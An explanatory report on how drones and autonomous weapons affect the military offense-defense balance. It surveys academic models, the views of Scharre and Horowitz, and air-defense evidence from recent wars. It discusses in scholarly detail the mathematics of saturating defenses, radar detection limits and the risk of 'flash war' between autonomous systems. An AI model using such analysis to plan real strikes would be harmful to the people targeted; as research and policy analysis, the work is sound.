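# Autonomous weapons, drone swarms and the military offense-defense balance

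## What does it mean for a weapon to favor attack or defense?

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given objective. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since the 1970s to explain why war is more likely in some periods than in others. Governments had already argued about it at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, which tried and failed to limit "offensive" weapons. Drones have revived the argument. They are now cheap enough for armies to use in very large numbers, and software is increasingly flying them and finding their targets. Some analysts expect this to help the attacker, because a defense can stop only a limited number of drones at once, while others expect it to help the defender, because drones easily find and hit an army crossing open ground.

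The two camps are often talking about different kinds of fighting. A drone can slip past air defenses to burn an oil depot, but it can also help hold ground by breaking up an infantry assault. The same technology could therefore make it easier to raid a country but harder to invade it.

### Putting a number on it

The simplest way to state a balance is in money. In a 1995 article the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones imagined a state that must spend $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has spent $1 million and fights defensively. The balance there is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, tie the ratio to land: take what the attacker must pay for forces able to seize territory, and divide it by what the defender has paid for the forces in the way. On either definition a higher number means a harder attack. (The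 old rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's strength, which Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, repeats, happens to give the same figure, but it counts troops and not dollars.)

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find two hidden assumptions in these definitions. Lynn-Jones's version implies that if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million just beats $2 million. That need not hold, and their own model concerns how the ratio moves as both sides spend more. Both versions also treat an attack as something that either succeeds or fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe start instead from a function F(A, D), the degree of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Pick the level of success that matters, S*, find the smallest A that reaches it, and divide:

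$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

The balance can also be written as a ratio with the defender's spending on top, so that a bigger number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio of attacker's to defender's spending then becomes one third. Degrees of success matter a good deal for drones. If 10 drones out of 100 reach an air base, they may be enough to close the runway for a day but not to flatten the base, so whether the raid succeeded depends on its aim.

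Measuring such a ratio is another matter. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, doubts that anyone can do it precisely, but he describes how one might try. Each year the US Army would stage a battle at its training center in the California desert. The defending commander gets a fixed sum and buys whatever conventional weapons and troops seem best, at going prices. The attacking commander gets more and more money until the attack succeeds in, say, 70 or 90 percent of the runs. The attacker's final budget gives the balance for that year, and the change from year to year shows what new technology has done. (Should the Army decline, he suggests a computer simulation.)

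Suppose the attacker and the defender can both buy drones. Drones favor attack if they lower the cost of attacking even when the defender also has them and spends sensibly. This definition doesn't require sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones, which is rarely possible. Lynn-Jones can name only a few items that are almost purely offensive, such as bridging equipment, which is useful mainly to an army crossing rivers in another country.

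### Why states care

When states arm to feel safer, they frighten their neighbors, who arm in turn. This is the security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on the offense-defense balance. If defense costs less than attack, a state can answer its neighbor's buildup with a smaller one of its own, and the cycle of arming dies down. If attack costs less, the state has to answer with a larger buildup, and both sides have more to fear from each other and more to gain from striking first.

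The advantage of striking first is separate from the advantage of being able to attack cheaply. Glaser and Kaufmann argue for keeping the two distinct, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. A stock of cheap drones scattered across a thousand sheds is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so its owner has little reason to fire first, however well the drones perform in combat.

Some scholars doubt that easier attack leads to more war. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, for the argument that offense dominance on land makes the outcome of a war more variable. A war could end in either rapid conquest or defeat, and that risk may deter cautious leaders from starting one. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If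 so, the offense-defense balance would explain little about when they compete.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that easy attack leads to war but does not always leave states worse off. In their model, two equal states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defense is strong, a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, states need more arms to deter each other, and eventually deterrence fails. Beyond a certain point, further offensive advantage makes wars shorter and arming less worthwhile, because being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger army. States therefore fare worst when offensive advantage is intermediate, because they arm heavily and fight long wars.

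The three authors urge caution about this result, and drones are another reason for it. The benefit in the model depends on a decisive war that eliminates the loser, after which the winner no longer needs to arm. Bombardment rarely eliminates a state. A weapon that made raids cheap but left conquest hard would therefore lead to more attacks without producing the decisive victory that lets the winner stop arming.

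Leaders act on the offense-defense balance they believe exists, and governments have often overrated attack. In 1914 most European governments expected a war as quick and decisive as Prussia's in the 1860s and 1870s and felt pressure to move first, although machine guns and barbed wire had made it ruinous to advance across open ground. Bressler and colleagues list campaigns that planners expected to be swift but that became years of attrition, including Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914, Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that scholars and officials likewise assumed drones favored attack and discussed the consequences without checking whether drones could get past modern air defenses.

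### One weapon, several balances

Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance, because the ratio depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the parties. Lohn, writing about cyber conflict, also concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible, since people use the term to refer to expense, damage and the power to coerce.

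Whether a weapon favors attack or defense depends most on the attacker's objective. An attacker who wants to seize land must move soldiers forward and keep them supplied and alive, while one who wants to destroy a power station only needs to get enough explosive through. Success is harder to measure when the aim is to coerce a population, because it depends on whether the people or their government give in, and the number of drones that arrived is a poor guide to that. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's criteria to the defense of Taiwan. They argue that drones can help the island by wearing down an invader and complicating its logistics, if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. We can infer little from this about whether drones could protect the island from bombardment.

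Whether a weapon favors attack or defense also depends on the level of war. A weapon may help the attacker in a single fight (the tactical level) but make no difference to a campaign (the operational level) or to the war as a whole (the strategic level). It may even favor defense at one level and attack at another. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives the example of automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. These guns are tactically defensive, but if they are protecting an invasion force, they serve a strategic offensive. Calcara and colleagues add a technical level below these three, which concerns only whether a given aircraft can penetrate a given air defense. They work at that level because results at higher levels also depend on how commanders use their forces and on factors such as alliances and national wealth.

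They also distinguish a shift toward the offense from offense dominance, using radar as an example. Suppose a new kind of aircraft cuts the distance at which a defender can detect it by 100 kilometers. If the distance falls from 300 kilometers to 200, attacking becomes easier, but the defender still has time to react. If it falls from 130 kilometers to 30, the defender may have no time at all. The improvement is the same in both cases, but attack becomes easier than defense only in the second. Headlines about drones tend to report the improvement without the starting point, which readers need to tell the two cases apart.

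### When the stronger side wins

A lopsided victory is weak evidence about the offense-defense balance if the winner was richer, more skillful or further ahead in technology. For example, an army that has mastered armed drones might invade and defeat a neighbor that has neither drones nor a working defense against them. The victory would reflect the attacker's lead in innovation. It would not show that drones favor attack, because the neighbor might well have stopped the invasion if it had held the same lead.

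Such leads also fade, because major powers copy one another and, as Lynn-Jones notes, new military technology tends to spread fairly quickly. The offense-defense balance is the advantage to attack or defense that remains once both sides have the weapon and have learned to use it.

Scholars disagree about how much else to exclude from the balance. Bressler and colleagues exclude only the quantity of arms, so their version includes doctrine, geography and nationalism. A still broader version adds alliances and the popularity of governments, and Lynn-Jones reports that the political scientist Richard Betts dismissed it as a "gross megavariable". Others treat skill as central, which means a balance exists only between two particular states. The narrow technological version is the most useful for judging what drones change, because it holds everything except technology constant. Real wars don't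 allow that. On the front line in Ukraine, drones work alongside mines and artillery, and no one can rerun the fighting without the drones.

### The drones

The word "drone" covers very different machines. Earlier debates focused on large reusable drones, which are aircraft that carry cameras and missiles and return after a mission. Calcara and colleagues study those with a takeoff weight above 600 kilograms. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 has a wingspan of 12 meters and the American MQ-9A Reaper one of 20 meters, compared with 9.5 meters for an F-16 fighter. Calcara and colleagues leave out the smallest drones, which they argue have too little range and payload to achieve more than tactical effects. Their conclusions therefore do not automatically apply to the cheap weapons that have since become common on the battlefield.

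A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers through its camera, usually into its target. Because of its short range, it is used mainly at the front line, where it can hit both soldiers in trenches and vehicles advancing on them. A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, flies much farther and destroys itself when it hits its target. Militaries use it like a slow, inexpensive cruise missile to attack cities, power plants and bases. Interceptor drones chase and destroy other drones in flight. They are the clearest example of a drone built for defense, though an advancing army can also use them for protection.

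### From remote control to autonomy

Kallenborn defines autonomy as reducing human involvement in command and control. Autonomy comes in degrees, and militaries can add some to almost any weapon.

A person flies a remotely controlled drone for the whole flight, normally over a radio link. Electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving the radio and satellite signals that many drones depend on, can cut that link and make the drone useless. A one-way attack drone on a preset course needs no pilot. It flies to coordinates chosen by a human, and a simple model will do so even if the target is no longer there. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, usually after a human has chosen the target, so jamming near the target is less effective. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

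By that standard, autonomous weapons are old. Kallenborn counts land and sea mines, which are set off by a mechanical trigger, as extremely simple autonomous weapons. He writes that most autonomous weapons now in use are for tactical defense, while some loitering munitions, which search for radars, are used for attack. A newer goal is software that can pick out a target in cluttered surroundings, but such software can fail. A system that recognizes a tank on a sunny day may miss the same tank in fog or behind a tree.

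Kallenborn suspects that the unreliability of autonomous weapons helps defenders, who have more control over the ground where the weapons must work. Defensive weapons may also be cheaper because they can wait in place and do not need to move. He weighs these advantages against the worry that armies of machines make war easier to start, because fewer soldiers are at risk. That may be true, but it concerns the willingness to fight and does not change the investment ratio.

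Coordination is separate from autonomy in choosing targets. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that if a defender shoots one down, another can take over its task. Drones launched together without such coordination are a mass launch. Either can saturate a defense, which means sending more weapons at it than it can engage. An air defense system can deal with a limited number of targets at a time and has a finite stock of munitions, and both limits apply whether or not the incoming drones exchange information. When hundreds of Shaheds cross a border in one night, each on its own preset route, the raid tests how well a defense copes with large numbers of drones but provides no evidence about swarms.

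## What do Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz argue about autonomy and military power?

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz are two of the best-known American writers on autonomous weapons, and both have worked on Pentagon policy for them. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024. They agree that cheap drones have made quantity important again. Scharre has written more about how machines might act too fast for the people in charge to control them, and Horowitz more about why some militaries benefit from a new weapon while others with the same weapon do not.

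### Cheap robots and the return of numbers

Scharre (2015) reported in *Unleash the Swarm* that from 2001 to 2008 the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 percent after inflation, while the number of ships fell by 10 percent and the number of aircraft by 20 percent. Other countries were meanwhile acquiring accurate missiles, which they could concentrate on the few targets in a small fleet. In *The Coming Swarm*, Scharre (2014) proposed reversing this trend by building large numbers of low-cost systems to overwhelm the enemy's defenses.

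Uncrewed vehicles are cheaper because commanders can accept losing them, so builders can omit much of the armor and the same budget buys more vehicles. Scharre (2015), in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, gives the example of the Army's old M113 carriers, which are too thinly armored to take soldiers into future wars but could be converted into robots for tens of thousands of dollars each. A large robot force also loses strength gradually, since losing one robot out of 200 barely changes it, whereas losing one ship out of two halves a fleet. Large numbers also saturate defenses, because guns fire in one direction at a time and even a laser, which costs little to fire, generally needs several seconds on each target.

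Critics replied that anti-aircraft guns would shoot such swarms down cheaply. The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) reproduces the exchange, in which Scharre agreed that the robots were vulnerable but argued that they "don't have to be survivable" if they are cheap enough to lose. This answer is incomplete, because if a burst of gunfire costs less than the drone it destroys, the attacker loses more money than the defender on each drone shot down and has to send more drones than the guns can engage in the time available. Whether it can do so depends on how many guns there are and where they are placed.

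Scharre also insisted that "a deluge is not a swarm". Drones in a swarm coordinate, so they could attack from several directions at once, repair gaps in a communications network or pool their sensor readings to identify a target. He adopted the analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt's account of how fighting developed from melee to massed formations, then maneuver, then swarming, with each stage requiring more communication. His example of a human swarm is the London riots of 2011. Rioters told one another by phone where the police barricades were, scattered, and regrouped elsewhere faster than the police could respond. Armies find this hard to copy because small isolated groups of soldiers are easy to destroy. He thought the tactic would suit robots better because they are expendable.

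Scharre warns, however, that if the members of a swarm can't share information quickly, the fight falls back into melee. Even a swarm that needs no radio link to a pilot needs links among its drones, and an enemy could try to jam those too. Scharre's evidence in 2015 came from demonstrations, such as one in which small Navy boats practiced escorting a ship on the James River in Virginia. Scharre (2026) still places intelligent swarms of thousands in the future and writes that most drones are remotely piloted or use simple automation, so the wars of the 2020s have tested his claim about large numbers of cheap drones far more thoroughly than his claim about coordination.

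### When machines set the pace

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre asks why a military would let a weapon choose its own targets. One reason is jamming, since a drone that can finish its mission alone doesn't need the radio link. Scharre reports that by 2026 many Ukrainian drones could fly the last several hundred meters to a target after losing contact with the pilot. Another reason is human reaction time, since missiles arriving from several directions may leave a ship's crew too little time to approve each shot.

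Competition can then push both sides to automate more than either wants. Suppose two states would each prefer that a person approve every shot. If one suspects that the other will let its machines fire without approval, it could lose the battle while waiting for approval, so it automates as well. The other state reasons the same way, and both end up with faster, less supervised forces and no advantage over each other.

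Scharre compares this with automated share trading, where firms compete to respond fractions of a second faster. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Trading programs had reacted to one another's sales in ways their designers did not intend. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". For example, two rival navies might have autonomous patrol boats in a strait that both claim. If one boat swerved to avoid a collision, the software on an opposing boat might classify the swerve as an attack and fire, and the boats around them might return fire. The fighting could spread before any officer understood how it began. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no similar authority could halt fighting between two hostile states. Scharre also asks how leaders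 would end a war moving that fast, and thinks no one has a good answer yet.

The argument that a flash war could happen relies on an analogy with automated trading, which is loose in places. Trading programs constantly deal with unknown counterparties, whereas most autonomous weapons do nothing until someone activates them, and a government could leave them switched off in a crisis. The danger is greater where rival machines already patrol close together, or where leaders have authorized weapons in advance to fire automatically. It also differs from the dangers that offense-defense theory usually considers, because a flash war could start even if attacking were expensive and neither side gained anything by striking first.

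Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* also examined how faster operations and weaker human control could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. But most of his work concerns how weapons spread and who benefits from them.

### Who can make use of an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that inventing a new way of fighting matters less than being able to adopt it. In his adoption-capacity theory, adoption requires money and organizational capital. The money required depends on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organizational capital is a military's ability to change its training, career paths and idea of its main task. Older organizations with a narrow view of their mission tend to have less of it.

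Innovations differ in how much money and reorganization they require. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and a navy willing to reorganize around aircraft, so few states have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a large change in how a militant group operates, and Horowitz found that younger groups adopted it more readily than older ones with settled habits. In general, an expensive innovation that requires little reorganization favors states that are already rich and powerful. When an innovation requires a lot of reorganization, an established power may fail to adopt it and lose ground to a newcomer.

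Small drones are cheap and use parts that civilian industry already makes, so the theory implies that they should spread quickly. The organizational change they require is harder to judge. One soldier can learn to fly an FPV drone without much change to his army, but an army that uses thousands of drones a week needs new units, a steady supply of spare parts and a way to update software as the enemy's jamming changes. Many armed groups should therefore be able to get drones, but only some should get the full benefit.

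In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz extended the argument to software. He describes AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon such as the battleship. It can improve logistics, image analysis and targeting. Who gains depends largely on where the progress takes place. Advances from commercial firms will spread fast and any early lead will be short, but the leading powers can keep their advantage for longer if the important military uses have no civilian counterpart.

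Scharre similarly argues in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that data, computing power, talent and institutions will decide which countries gain most from AI. Institutions are the armed forces, firms and agencies that have to turn the other three into something useful. He is cautious about predicting the result. In 1913, a decade after the first powered flight, militaries used airplanes mainly for reconnaissance, and Scharre points out that nothing yet hinted at the bomber fleets of the Second World War.

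By 2026 Scharre was putting even more weight on adoption, and his argument closely resembled the one in Horowitz's book. He writes that which military first adopts an AI tool matters more than which country first develops it. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. He also gives the example of Britain, which built the first aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States after giving control of naval aviation to its air force.

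Scharre has changed his mind about American power. In 2015 he thought the United States might go into future wars with "better technology and greater numbers" than its enemies. He now writes that it has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies and can't expect to regain one. He did see part of the problem early, predicting in an article excerpted by CNAS (2015) that swarms would appeal most to forces without the US military's institutional and cultural hurdles.

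The production figures support both men. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million drones a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, although the American economy is 140 times larger. Replicator, a Pentagon program announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, delivered only hundreds. Money is plainly not the obstacle, but bad organization explains only part of the gap. Ukraine is fighting for survival, and the US military avoids the cheap Chinese drones that dominate the civilian market. Scharre himself recalls that after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armored vehicles a priority in 2007, the Pentagon fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half, which suggests that a large bureaucracy can move fast when its leaders feel enough pressure.

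Scharre and Horowitz differ somewhat on how much hardware still matters. Scharre treats computing power as the modern counterpart of factory capacity. He wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, because even a military with a good model needs many chips to use AI widely. He sees no similar constraint on cheap drones, because they need no special technology.

### Precise mass

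When the financial barrier falls, militaries can field large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. Horowitz has called this "precise mass" since 2024, and it is his best-known recent idea. Militaries once had to choose between numbers and accuracy. In the Second World War, air forces dropped enormous numbers of bombs, and fewer than 20 percent landed within 1,000 feet of their targets. From the 1970s, the United States bought fewer, more expensive weapons that rarely missed.

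*Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains why other countries took so long to follow the United States in precision strike. A military had to combine satellites or aircraft to find the target, a platform to carry the weapon and a munition that could hit. Most of these were expensive, and using them well required trained people and a suitable doctrine. Using a dataset of eight technologies, from submarines to satellites, Horowitz and Schwartz found that the United States had kept a strong lead in quality since at least the late 1980s. Commercial satellites, cheaper manufacturing and the spread of know-how about guidance have since made basic precision strike possible for Iran and even for the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that has attacked shipping in the Red Sea.

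Precise mass is less technically demanding than Scharre's swarm because the weapons don't have to coordinate or choose their own targets. Mass launches of Shaheds therefore count as precise mass, so Horowitz can cite a lot of evidence from current wars. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, he says that the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran definitively shows a change in the character of warfare.

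Horowitz does not think cheap weapons will replace expensive ones. He and Schwartz recommend a mix in which cheap drones wear down or overwhelm defenses and stealthy aircraft or submarines destroy the main target. Submarines should remain useful because an enemy that can't find them can't hit them, however many drones it has. Scharre had also called for a mix of high- and low-cost systems in 2015, so he and Horowitz largely agree about what the Pentagon should buy.

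Horowitz returned to the subject in July 2025 in an article on recent drone operations by Ukraine and Israel, written with Schwartz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025) summarizes the article as describing a turning point in the power of low-cost, AI-enabled systems against traditional platforms. That June, Ukraine had launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases, and Israel had used drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran. Both raids depended on months of secret preparation to get short-range drones close to their targets. They are good evidence that a cheap weapon can destroy an expensive aircraft on the ground, but they provide much less evidence about whether an attacker could do the same without surprise, and none about taking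 territory. By May 2026 Horowitz was making the case to another service, in the War on the Rocks article *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*.

### How close must the human be?

Scharre helped create the US military's guidelines on autonomous weapons, according to the host of his 2018 Carnegie Council talk on his book, *Army of None*. The Pentagon issued those guidelines as Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and Horowitz's office rewrote the directive in 2023. Their views on human control therefore start from the same document.

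Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each use of a weapon, though officials often claim it does. He says his office deliberately left the phrase out of the US directive on autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, and for some autonomous weapons it adds two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Weapons that only defend ships and bases are exempt from these reviews. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a separate US policy promises to keep a human in the loop for decisions about their use.

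Horowitz's main example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but when too many missiles approach at once, the sailor can switch it to a mode that fires without further approval. People exercise judgment when a commander authorizes the gun's use and when the sailor changes the mode. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he adds that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He would treat a future missile that picks out enemy aircraft with its own camera like the Phalanx, because an accountable person decides to launch it. He finds an autonomous tank harder to accept, because a ground battlefield is cluttered and contains many kinds of target.

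Scharre's worry about autonomous weapons comes partly from his own military service. In *Army of None* he recalls a girl of five or six who circled his team in the mountains of Afghanistan while reporting its position to the Taliban. He reads the law of war as allowing the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them considered it. A machine that followed the law strictly might have fired. He doubts that states would obey a ban on all autonomous weapons, but he discusses narrower options, such as a ban on those that target people, and a general principle that humans must remain involved in decisions about lethal force.

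Scharre and Horowitz both want human judgment and disagree mainly about when a person has to exercise it. Horowitz is persuasive about a missile that flies for a few minutes toward a known group of enemy ships, because little can change between launch and strike. His argument is weaker for a drone that searches a wide area for hours, because the commander who launched it can't know who will be there when it finds something. He also judges each weapon separately, by whether it works reliably and lawfully. Weapons that all passed that test could still start a flash war through the way two sides' machines reacted to each other, and neither side can test its software against the other's before a crisis.

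After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control.

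### Attack and defense

Scharre thinks striking a defended target has become easier. He wrote in 2015 that missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, and he made the same point about Iran's drones in 2026. But he never describes swarms as purely offensive. His early examples include small boats that shield a larger ship and drones that hunt incoming drones.

His view of ground combat is less clear. He observes that drones over Ukraine have made it difficult for either side to mass forces. This usually hurts attackers more, because they have to concentrate troops to break through, yet he concludes that armies should hide and disperse. In 2015 he had imagined robots at the front of an advance, finding the enemy and taking the first losses. If that worked, attackers would lose fewer soldiers crossing open ground, and the advantage could move back toward them.

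Horowitz and Schwartz likewise find that large air attacks often cost the defender more than the attacker, and that combined arms, the use of infantry, armor and artillery together, remains essential to winning wars. They do not think the cost problem is permanent, and they want Washington to buy cheaper defenses. Scharre does too, and thinks the United States needs many more low-cost interceptors just to keep pace. Neither Scharre nor Horowitz estimates how cheap or numerous those defenses would have to be before a mass raid was no longer worth launching.

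## Do large numbers of cheap drones overwhelm defenses?

A large enough raid will get some drones through any air defense, but the defender can respond by buying more interceptors. The effect on the offense-defense balance depends on which side gains when both keep buying. Garfinkel and Dafoe built two simple models of this and got different results from each.

### When both sides buy more

In the missile model, an attacker fires at a warship that protects itself with interceptor missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe adapt the formula for expected hits from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress:

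$$E[S] = Q \cdot A \cdot (1-P)^{D/A}$$

The ship divides D interceptors evenly among A attacking missiles, so it fires D/A interceptors at each one. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, so the chance that a missile survives them all is (1−P)^(D/A). A missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship.

Suppose Q is 1, P is 0.8 and the ship has one interceptor for each missile. Ten missiles then produce 2 expected hits, and 100 missiles produce 20. The defense stops 80 percent in both cases, but a ship that survives two hits may well not survive 20. To keep expected hits at 2, the ship would need two interceptors per missile against 50 missiles and three per missile against 250. As the attack grows 25-fold, from 10 missiles to 250, the number of interceptors needed grows 75-fold, from 10 to 750.

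The attacker gains even more if the defender can't add interceptors to match. Against 200 interceptors, 100 missiles produce 4 hits but 200 missiles produce 40, because each missile now faces one interceptor instead of two. This is why saturation is attractive to an attacker. The model somewhat exaggerates the problem because it assumes the ship fires all its interceptors at once. A real crew with enough time can fire, see what it hit, and fire again only at the missiles that remain.

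In the invasion model, an army tries to break through a front that it can attack at any of 10 points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly across them. The attacker needs more than a 2:1 advantage at a point to get anyone through, and neither side benefits from putting more than one unit of force at a single point. The results below assume that the two sides have equal forces.

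| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

With small forces the attacker can mass everything against a thinly held point, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. As both armies grow, the defender fills the gaps. At five units it has half a unit everywhere, and the attacker, who can't pack in more than one, has nowhere left to get the advantage it needs. They call this defensive saturation. (The name is unfortunate, because saturating a defense usually means overwhelming it.)

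Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever reach that stage with missiles. Interceptors sometimes miss, and if a ship fired enough of them to block every path, they might interfere with or destroy one another. Defensive drones might do better because they could hover around the target, coordinate their movements and attack several incoming drones in turn. A big enough swarm might therefore leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and they note that it would matter less if guns turned out to be the main defense.

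### Hiding and finding

The interception rate is an assumed input to the missile model. Many analysts expected a low rate for drones because they thought drones were too small, slow and low-flying for radar to detect. Calcara and colleagues checked those three claims against the engineering literature in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*

Small size gives drones only limited protection from radar. The range at which a radar detects an object grows with the fourth root of the object's radar cross section, a measure of how much energy it reflects. Halving the cross section cuts the range by only about 15 percent, and a 99 percent reduction cuts it by about two thirds. A Russian early warning radar that detects a target with a cross section of 10 square meters at 350 kilometers can still detect one of 0.1 square meters at 120 kilometers. The cameras and missiles that large armed drones carry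 under the body also reflect a good deal of energy.

Flying low is more effective, because the curvature of the earth hides the aircraft. A ground radar can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometers from more than 400 kilometers away, but one at 200 meters from only 80 kilometers, which gives 16 minutes' warning at the cruising speed of an American Reaper. Defenders can extend that range by putting radars on masts, hills or aircraft, and flying low brings a drone within range of guns. Flying slowly also works, because radars discard slow-moving echoes to avoid tracking birds and road traffic. But engineers can change those filters, and modern computers can handle the extra tracks.

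All these remedies exist, but a country has to buy them and put them in the right places. An airborne radar over the capital does not protect a refinery 1,000 kilometers away. Calcara and colleagues show that a modern, layered defense can detect drones, but not that most countries have such a defense everywhere they need it.

Calcara and colleagues are more cautious about saturation, and accept that large numbers of drones may yet favor the attacker. But they point out that defenders can use numbers too, and that jamming doesn't consume ammunition. Guns can also engage many targets cheaply. The Russian Pantsir system can fire 750 rounds before reloading, at 2,500 rounds a minute, or 18 seconds of continuous fire. How many drones that would stop depends on accuracy, and manufacturers now sell shells that burst in front of the target and release a cloud of tungsten pellets.

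*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a second 2022 article by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, examines three recent wars rather than engineering. It describes air warfare as a competition between hiding and finding. A radar must transmit to find an aircraft, which reveals the radar's position, and an aircraft must approach its target to strike it, which exposes the aircraft to radar. The article argues that success depends on which side is better at hiding and finding, and that removing the pilot changes little.

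In 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who was trying to capture the Libyan capital, Tripoli, used Pantsir air defense systems to shoot down so many of the government's Turkish drones that it stopped flying them. That November, Turkey sent the government two batteries of Hawk missiles and an advanced jamming system. The Hawks shot down Haftar's drones, the jamming system blinded his air defenses, and the government's drones resumed their strikes. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars and aimed with optical sensors instead. They shot down several more Turkish drones this way, but too late to affect the campaign.

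In Syria, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers through their phones, jammed the radars and then attacked with drones. The Turkish forces lost much of their advantage once the Syrians put away their phones and communicated on paper. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan flew old An-2 propeller planes by remote control as decoys. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the planes, which revealed the crews' positions. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around 60 air defense systems early in the war, many of them designed in the 1960s and 1970s, but were less effective when Armenia brought in newer systems.

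Calcara and colleagues argue convincingly that large drones can't defeat a competent air defense by themselves. But Nagorno-Karabakh supports their case less than the other two wars do, because Azerbaijan successfully sacrificed bait planes and many of the weapons that hit the radars. Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on its military as Armenia, though, so its victory is weak evidence about the offense-defense balance.

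Even in Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan needed infantry to take ground. About 400 of its special forces soldiers marched for five days to the city of Shusha and fought for it street by street, while fog kept Azerbaijan from using drones against Armenian armor.

### Drones built to be lost

Both articles cover only drones above 600 kilograms, which excludes the Shahed, at roughly 200. That matters because Calcara and colleagues judge drones partly by how many their owners lose. Libya's government had lost 22 of its 24 drones by mid-2020, a severe loss for a force that meant to reuse them. A one-way attack drone like the Shahed is not meant to return, so its owner cares about how many arrive and what they destroy.

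Few of the drones in Russia's raids on Ukraine get through. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the London defense institute RUSI, gives a penetration rate of 8 to 10 percent for cheap strikes. If each drone has an independent 10 percent chance, Russia must send 22 to be 90 percent sure that at least one gets through. At these rates, small improvements in the defense make a large difference. Raising the interception rate from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of arrivals, so Russia would have to send twice as many drones to do the same damage.

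Russia has still found Shahed drones useful, because it had too few missiles to keep hitting the same places. Early in 2022 it fired five to nine cruise missiles at each of several air bases, whereas the United States had fired 59 at a single Syrian base in 2017. From April to July Russia used about 2,000 missiles of all types, typically four to ten per strike, and seldom returned to a target soon enough to prevent repairs. The Shaheds arrived late that year, and Russia began to concentrate on the power grid, using the drones against small targets such as substations and keeping its cruise missiles for major power plants.

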